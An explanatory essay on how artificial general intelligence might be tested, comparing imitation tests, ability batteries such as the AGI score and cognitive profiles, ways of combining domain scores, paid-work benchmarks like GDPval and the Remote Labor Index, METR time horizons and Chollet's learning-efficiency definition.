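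Hayes and Ford's objection is stronger against the test as a research goal than against a pass as evidence of intelligence. Faking typing errors does not make a machine more useful, but a machine that hides its talent for arithmetic still has that talent, and it needs some understanding of people to know what to hide. French later took a similar view of the goal in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), arguing that computers should interact with people and stop imitating them.

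### How much could a harder test show?

Hayes and Ford also object that a Turing test is an experiment designed to find no difference. If the judge finds none, either there is none or the judge did not look hard enough, and Turing's rules don't specify how hard to look. The obvious remedy is to have the judge question more thoroughly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Shieber quotes, thought that the test as Turing conceived it was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

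An expert judge with several hours and no restriction on subjects can ask for anything that people can express in text. The judge might invent a card game, explain the rules and play it, or ask for a computer program and then change the requirements. A contract with a hidden contradiction would test careful reading, and a story about a family quarrel would test whether the machine understands why one of the characters is angry. A machine that handled all this would have shown many of the abilities that a comprehensive test is meant to sample.

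To pass, the machine only has to keep up with the human witness. If the judge asks for a computer program and the witness cannot write one, the machine can safely decline too, and probably should. However long the conversation, a single witness limits the test to what one person can do. Morris and colleagues instead ask for the level of the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and no one person has all those skills.

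The organisers of an imitation test could cover more subjects by using many human witnesses. They would compare the machine with a chemist on chemistry, a lawyer on contracts and so on, and have an expert in each field ask the questions. With enough fields, the test would come close to a comprehensive one. But hiding which party is human would then add very little, because the judge could mark the answers right or wrong without guessing who gave them.

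### What conversation leaves out

Some abilities do not show up in written conversation, however good it is. A judge cannot tell from text whether a candidate can follow a film or pick out a friend's voice at a noisy party. Hours of questioning can test whether a candidate picks up a new card game, but not whether it can learn a job over several weeks, as a new employee does. Such learning matters a great deal under METR's definition of AGI, which includes projects that last for months.

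The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in what it does as well as in what it says. It would have to recognise objects, handle them and move among them, as well as talk about them. He was responding partly to the worry that a program might manipulate words without connecting them to the things they stand for. A robot that fetches the right cup when asked has made at least part of that connection. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) treats indistinguishability as a scientific criterion, so for Harnad it is not enough for a machine to fool people for a few minutes.

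French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argues that Harnad's bodily extension of the test is unnecessary because a person's body shapes the associations behind their answers, so written questions can already reveal physical differences between the candidates. If language models can learn those associations from text, this argument fails and Harnad's extension tests something new, though AGI may not require it. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their definition, so under it a robot's clumsiness would not count against it, but poor learning or poor understanding of what it saw still could.

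No version of the imitation test gives a useful grade of intelligence. French complained that the test "admits of no degrees", although intelligence plainly varies by degree among spiders, dogs, children and adults. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* also criticizes the test for being all or nothing and giving no idea of what partial success would look like. Modern experiments report a win rate, but this is not a reliable measure of intelligence, since GPT-4.5's roughly doubled with a change of prompt.

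A comprehensive test measures a machine's abilities directly, without requiring it to pass for human. This makes grading possible, but someone must choose the tasks, and developers may be able to train for them.

| | Imitation test | Comprehensive test |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The machine's conversation with a person's | The machine's results on each task with those of a stated group of people |
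| Who judges | A person who must tell human from machine | Markers or software that follow a scoring rule |
| What it samples | Whatever the judge thinks of asking | Tasks that the designers choose to cover each main ability |
| Graded result | None for ability; a win rate counts the judges' mistakes | A score for each ability, which one can also combine into a single number |
| How to game it | Play a persona, make deliberate mistakes, hide superior skills, keep to small talk | Train on leaked questions, practise the test's own formats, choose tasks or weights that favour the system |

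## What would a test of every main human mental ability contain, and how would it be scored?

A comprehensive test starts with a list of abilities. Psychologists have spent more than a century drawing up such lists for people, and two groups of AI researchers have adapted their work for machines. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues add up results in ten areas to get a single AGI score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten abilities, without calculating a total. A total is easier to quote, but GPT-5's depends heavily on how one combines the ten results, because one of them is zero.

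### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Later researchers gave large sets of tests to many people and used a method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which results rise and fall together. Suppose that people who can repeat a long list of digits can usually repeat a long list of words too, but are only slightly better than others at completing a pattern of shapes. The two list tests then probably draw on one ability and the pattern test on another.

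The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory arranges the results of such studies in three layers. The top layer is one general ability. The middle layer holds broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and acquired knowledge. The bottom layer holds more than 80 narrow abilities, such as associative memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in Kevin McGrew's version, which include smell, touch and the control of movement. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individual patients now follow the theory, openly or in effect.

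### The AGI score

Hendrycks, McGrew and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They leave out the bodily abilities and adapt the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. A system with all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
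| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find $k$ so that $\int_0^\infty kxe^{-2x}\,dx = 1$ | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
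| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme when spoken | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from the two domains that cover images and sound. GPT-4, as assessed, could process neither, so it scored zero in both.

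Each domain has subdivisions that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 received full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), and no marks for adaptation. The standard test of adaptation is a card game in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right.

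The battery is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions, and graders may use whatever good tests exist at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, and it keeps the battery from going out of date when models score near the maximum on one benchmark. But two careful graders can give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

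A full score requires mastering everything on the list, and many well-educated adults could not solve the integral in the table. The threshold is therefore higher than the wording of the definition suggests, and GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts, including this one, lack a robust comparison with human performance.

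*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing definitions, rates the battery as partly stable. The domains come from an established theory, so nobody can quietly change them to suit a verdict on AI. But the designers chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight each domain and how to combine the results. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it can do all these things only when prompted.

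GPT-5's most serious gap is in long-term memory storage. The sample questions concern, for example, a conversation from yesterday or a film from last weekend. A typical language model works with the text it is given and does not learn from a conversation once it ends. Developers get around this by giving models very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, or by letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they can make a system look more general than it is. They also doubt that long inputs, which take a lot of computation, can work for jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

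They predicted in October 2025 that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% should not be read as an estimate for the best systems of 2026.

### Ten percentiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science rather than on one theory. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several basic faculties at once. Speed is not a separate faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would record it for every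 task.

Under the proposed rules, each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. The test questions should stay private so that no system can train on them, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Each ability should be tested with tasks that people find easy and tasks they find hard, in several formats, since a system that does well on multiple-choice questions may do worse when it has to write out an answer.

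The sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, and the system receives a percentile for each faculty. If it does better than 80% of the sample at reasoning and better than 5% at learning, its cognitive profile lists both numbers separately, without averaging them. Each score should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

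The paper contains no results for real systems, but it describes three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten will probably do well in many real settings. One in the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample on each faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum score is hard to estimate.

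Few people would meet the second standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, but even with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in eleven would meet the standard. The other ten would have the first profile, with significant weaknesses. A person who is above the median on everything is therefore unusually even and able, though the standard could still be right for a machine meant to do anything a person can do. It would help to report how many people in the sample have a profile as good as the system's.

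The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and would measure how well it remembers things regardless of how it does so. An assistant that keeps notes on every conversation could therefore earn credit for memory under their framework, while Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the notes as another workaround. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their approach, which is that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can search the internet. They would settle such cases task by task.

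When Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026, good benchmarks existed for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but many were public, so models might have seen the questions. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, invited the public to build tests for the areas with the weakest benchmarks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with entries due by 16 April and results on 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account of his benchmark for executive functions, explains that the contest was meant to address a flaw in existing benchmarks. They mix recall with reasoning, so a good result may show only that a model has seen something similar before.

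### What one zero does to the total

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score alone. They write that a system with 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend also reporting the score for each domain. They also concede that weighting the ten domains equally is one choice among many. If memory storage carried 30% of the weight and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together carried 60%, it would score 74%.

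Changing the weights still allows a strength to make up for a weakness. Other kinds of average allow less of this. For a system with 90% in one domain and 10% in another, the arithmetic mean is 50%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 30%, and the lower score is of course 10%. GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the points available, have an arithmetic mean of

$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57.$$

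Their geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[10]{90\times100\times100\times70\times40\times0\times40\times40\times60\times30} = 0.$$

The lowest score is also 0, so under either of these rules GPT-5 has made no progress over GPT-4.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for something between these extremes. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

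Here $n$ is the number of domains and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores in them, with a tiny number $\varepsilon$ in place of any zero. With $p=1$ the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and with $p=-1$ the harmonic mean, which is stricter still (18% for the system with 90% and 10%). Fourati's coherence measure is the average over all these rules, from the strictest to the most lenient:

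$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{AGI}_p\,dp$$

He reports 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He calculated the GPT-5 figure from a total of 58%, and the current domain scores would put it at about 23%. The last column of the table below shows the results if GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
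| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 23% | 48% |

One extra point from a lenient grader would more than double the coherence measure. The choice of $\varepsilon$ also matters. Fourati's calculations treat a zero as one ten-thousandth of 1%, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is 0. Treating a zero as 1% would give a geometric mean of 39% and a coherence measure of 36%. The measure is useful as a warning that a profile contains a very low score, but the table of ten scores shows this more plainly and also shows which ability has the low score.

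Fourati adds that versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident and he makes such a comparison for only two models.

His main argument is that a system is limited by its weakest essential part. But this requires deciding which parts are essential. A deaf professor might score close to zero for auditory processing, and the lowest-domain rule would then put her general intelligence close to zero too. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Learning from experience is much more necessary, so a minimum score makes more sense for memory storage than for hearing.

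### Is there a general factor in AI systems?

A single score is somewhat justified for people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested whether the same holds for AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected published scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses a smaller set of five benchmarks and covers 19 models with scores on all of them. The five benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

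Krakauer then looked for the weighted sum of the five scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The best sum would account for about a fifth of the variation if the benchmarks had nothing in common, and all of it if they measured exactly the same thing. He found that it accounted for 90%, compared with typically 40–60% in tests of people.

Part of this is due to the passage of time. Among children aged 5 to 15, the older ones tend to spell better and run faster, so the two abilities would seem closely connected even if good spellers ran no faster than others their age. Newer models likewise tend to do better on everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found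 a similar general factor in a much larger sample, 591 models on 12 tests. Krakauer gives their figure as 66%.

The "fall" in his title is less certain. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones, which include models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise, but the 64% comes from only four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the general factor's share of the variation on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

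He also reports that once he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. However, the average would be about −0.25 even if no model specialised. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so subtracting it leaves five remainders that add up to nearly zero for each model, and when one is high, the others tend to be low. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate positively after the subtraction, as do school arithmetic and programming.

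A strong general factor would not justify using a single AGI score. Suppose that every model's memory score were a tenth of its mathematics score. The correlation would be perfect, so one number would rank the models correctly, but each would still have a poor memory. The factor describes differences between models, so it does not measure jaggedness, which is the unevenness of one model's profile. Krakauer's five benchmarks also leave out hearing, vision and long-term storage, so they cannot show whether these improve along with the rest.

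The cause of the factor is uncertain too. Language models share a basic design and much of their training text, and developers work to improve results on well-known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together. Krakauer says that Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "general achievement", which is closer to what a student has learnt than to an ability to solve new problems.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

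A written mathematics exam in English is a reasonable test of mathematics for pupils who speak English, but it may mostly test English for a pupil who is still learning the language. Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop giving human tests to AI and to develop special ones, treats this as a necessary condition for comparing people with language models. Without it, a difference in scores may reflect the test rather than a difference in ability.

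There is good evidence that personality and attitude tests fail this condition. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Such questionnaires often contain opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. The correlations between the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in the human samples but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and in some cases models that scored higher on a trait showed less of it in practice.

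These results do not transfer directly to tests of ability, because those tests have right answers and a model gains nothing by agreeing with everything. But ability tests can go wrong in other ways. In the AGI score, for example, GPT-4 received full marks for working memory for text, which graders test with short lists of digits or words. These lists are a good test for people because human working memory is small, but a language model can look back at the whole list while it answers, so the task is much easier for it. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's poor results in reading and proofreading to imprecise working memory, a weakness that the working memory test had missed.

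Factor analysis can also miss an ability that everybody has to about the same degree, because it identifies abilities from differences between people. A machine might lack such an ability without any of the standard tests revealing it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply to part of the objection. They test narrow abilities directly, so that strength in one ability does not obscure weakness in another. To catch models that have memorised the answers, they recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones. They also usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for success on the task. Burnell and colleagues are more willing to let the list of abilities change. They expect some human faculties not to matter for machines, and machines to have others that people lack, such as perceiving distance by laser. They say their framework concerns what a system can accomplish,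 not how.

This last reply is good if the ten faculties are only a checklist of things people can do, since a machine that plans a journey well has planned it well, whatever happens inside it. But a checklist has less support from the human research than it seemed to have. In people, a few short tasks can measure a broad ability because thousands of studies have shown which results go together. We can't assume that results group the same way in machines. Ilić and Gignac expected four groups of abilities below the general factor in the language models they tested, but found only one, which combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

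Dhar and colleagues would drop the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure a system's average performance over a wide range of tasks, and how its success declines as the tasks become harder. The second measurement separates a system that fails only the hardest tasks from one with the same average that fails some of the easiest. Their approach avoids the question of what a human test measures in a machine, but somebody still has to choose how often each kind of task occurs, and the average depends on that choice.

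Any list of abilities needs evidence that its scores predict performance outside the test. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point about scores based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Such a score can accurately describe how a system did on the tasks it took, but using it to predict success elsewhere requires results from new cases of the kind being predicted. Burnell and colleagues agree that this evidence still has to be gathered. They expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle to deal with people, but nobody has yet measured how much a low percentile in either faculty would affect job performance.

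## Can paid work serve as the test?

We can test a machine by giving it a job instead of predicting from its planning score how well it would do the job. Employers already pay for most skills that people have, so a list of occupations can provide the tasks, and the people in those occupations can provide the human baseline. The results depend greatly on the work chosen. On two benchmarks published in October 2025, GPT-5 had a 39% win rate against experienced professionals in one, which consists mostly of office tasks, but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the other.

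### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. The Foresight Institute reprints his sample of jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, marriage and family counsellor, roofer's helper and dishwasher. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

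Unlike an imitation test, this one gives a graded result, and a machine can't pass by talking like a mechanic if it can't repair an engine. But the fraction of jobs machines can do may rise without any single machine becoming more general, because a proofreading program and a dishwashing machine each add to it. Nilsson wanted general systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs. Without that condition, his test measures how much of the economy machines could run collectively.

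### The wording of OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a similar idea to define AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify how to measure whether a system meets this definition.

How autonomous a system is makes a large difference to how much work it saves. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, the study of office tasks, estimated that professionals needed 404 minutes per task on average and that GPT-5 was 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a result, and would have to do the task anyway if the result was not good enough, which the study assumed would happen 61% of the time. The expected time, in minutes, is then

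$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360,$$

which is only 11% less than if the expert had worked alone. A system that needed no review would save far more, provided that its mistakes were cheap.

"Outperform" leaves open whom the system must beat and how good the work has to be. Morris and colleagues interpret the charter as demanding, and match it to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but requires a system only to equal people. The standard of quality can matter as much as whom the system is compared with. Fortune (2026) describes MIT research in which AI models never had more than a 50% chance of producing "superior" work, however much time they had.

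"Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. In the benchmark of freelance projects, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but people had originally earned $1,280 for the ones Sonnet completed and $858 for the ones Grok completed. Similarly, a system could do most of the tasks in an economy but not the best-paid work.

Roofing is "economically valuable work", so the charter seems to require a robot. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Other tests are tied even more closely to money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used a profit threshold, and Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million. OpenAI now seems less attached to the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published that year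 focus more on the present than the charter did.

### GDPval

GDPval covers 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues chose them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, taking the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task for an audio technician is to draw a one-page plan of a touring band's stage, showing where each microphone and loudspeaker goes.

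Each task comes with a professional's finished work. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared this work with a model's, without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI has since reported about 74% for a newer model.

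A more recent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often graders would prefer a model's work to that of a human professional such as an accountant. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, but the next two models were within ten points, well inside the margin of error. One DeepSeek model has a rating of 1600 on the same scale. By the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 266 points means graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time.

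Every loss also counts the same in the win rate, however bad the work was. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The win rate also doesn't show how often professionals make mistakes this serious, which an employer would need to know.

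### The Remote Labor Index

The second benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contains 240 complete projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers. The projects include animations, architectural plans, games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some had taken more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

A system receives the brief and the files that the freelancer worked from. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of reviewers pass. At launch, the AI agent Manus had the highest rate, 2.5%. Common failures included unusable files, an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed between views.

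*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder attributes this result to Claude Fable 5, which was well ahead of Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). The researchers could assess Fable 5 on only 218 of the projects before the US government restricted access to it, but even if it had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the work was unacceptable, so reviewers could agree on most of it by rejecting it. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure therefore gives little evidence that reviewers would agree about good work, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the systems produce more complex work.

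### Why the two benchmarks give opposite impressions

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, and the kind of work probably explains more of the difference than the marking does. Both benchmarks compare the machine's work with a professional's and count equal quality as a success. But many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, while much of the Remote Labor Index consists of design, video and three-dimensional models. A system that makes an animation has to watch it to find the mistakes, and Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to poor checking of this kind.

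The freelance projects are also longer, and in GDPval too, models did worse on tasks that take people longer. GDPval's instructions are also unusually complete, and may specify where in the files to find a figure or how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

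GDPval is therefore more relevant to someone who writes reports for a living, and the Remote Labor Index to an animator. Neither is a representative sample of all paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems with higher scores on these benchmarks to be more useful in practice. But they argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

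### Grading by the length of the task

Another way to grade a system is by how long its tasks would take a person. Richard Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each one. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to do things like found a company. This definition replaces the single threshold with a scale, but people would still have to decide which tasks to include.

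METR measures something close to this, called a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $T$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (T/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Task length is the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

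A time horizon is weaker evidence of generality than Ngo's definition requires. His definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat most experts at them. METR's tasks come mainly from one line of work, and a model need only complete half of the tasks of a given length to reach that time horizon.

The latest reliable figure is about 12 hours, a rough estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly all the tasks in the set, METR can't tell how long tasks would have to be for the model to fail half of them. Ngo's one-month AGI would have to do tasks that take a person about 160 working hours, far more than 12.

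Few employers would accept a failure rate of one in two. For an 80% chance of success, the odds have to be four to one instead of even, so the formula gives a horizon of

$$h_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, fitted this well, with horizons of about 60 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. By the end of that year, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon had less than doubled. The length of task a model can handle therefore depends heavily on the success rate required.

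Reliability matters even more when one piece of work depends on another. Suppose a project has five stages, and an uncorrected mistake in any of them ruins it. A system with an 80% chance of completing each stage would finish about a third of such projects, while one with a 50% chance per stage would finish 3%.

### Abilities, deployment and whole jobs

Morris and colleagues object to defining AGI by economic value because some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They concede that the market may value these indirectly, since creative people sell books and chief executives need to understand others. Abilities that every employee has, such as remembering the previous day, are a harder case because nobody pays for them separately. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, but this hardly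 affected its performance on GDPval, where each task is self-contained and comes with the necessary files.

A second objection is that whether a machine does a job depends partly on law and custom. If only a licensed doctor may sign a prescription, a machine that diagnoses better than any doctor will not replace one. If AGI required machines to have taken over most work, a law could prevent a system from qualifying, however capable it was. Morris and colleagues therefore propose to judge a system by its potential, so that showing it can do the tasks at the required level is enough, even if nobody uses it for them. Sarma and colleagues likewise separate what a system can do from its use in the economy. This reply seems right, and it is practicable, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure performance at paid work without replacing any workers.

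Paid work serves best as a test for jobs that can be divided into finished pieces of work. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, because it involves the client, and project management, because it involves a team. A machine could score 100% on both and still be a poor colleague. Measuring its potential as a colleague would require something like a probation period, in which it worked under supervision for several months alongside new recruits.

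A job's duties also change, often because of automation. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* recounts that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The tellers spent less time counting money and more time dealing with customers. A machine that had mastered only the old duties would have passed an employment test at first but failed it after the job changed.

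Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point about the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs they took up next. They think an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too, unless it had simply been fitted to the test. But a high score on a fixed set of projects cannot show that a system can learn new jobs. Evaluators would have to give it a job that did not exist when its developers trained it and see how much instruction it needed.

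## Should a test measure skill or the speed of learning?

An employer can find out how quickly a machine learns by giving it a newly invented job. Benchmarks of existing work do not measure this. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is this ability to learn, and his ARC-AGI puzzles and games are the best-known attempt to measure it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, provided that the software around it preserved its reasoning between moves. This is strong evidence that the model learns quickly in small, closed games, but much weaker evidence that it does so elsewhere.

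### Skill that developers can buy

When a person plays chess well, we take it as a sign of general intelligence, because they must have learnt the game and could presumably have learnt many other things in the same way. Good play by a chess program is no such sign, because its programmers may have supplied the skill. Chollet (2019) argues more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task, even if it cannot cope with anything new.

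He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. Besides the skill itself, his calculation uses three quantities, each a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the part of this information that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, and a slow learner that needs the same lesson five times has to count it five times. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the system must still work out, because neither its starting state nor the simplest program that handles the practice examples supplies it. Each task then contributes

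$$\text{skill}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

to the total. Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training and over all the tasks in the range, with more weight for the tasks that the evaluator values more.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The other needs experience of 1.0, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0), or 0.5. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is three times as intelligent on this task, though a test of skill would show no difference.

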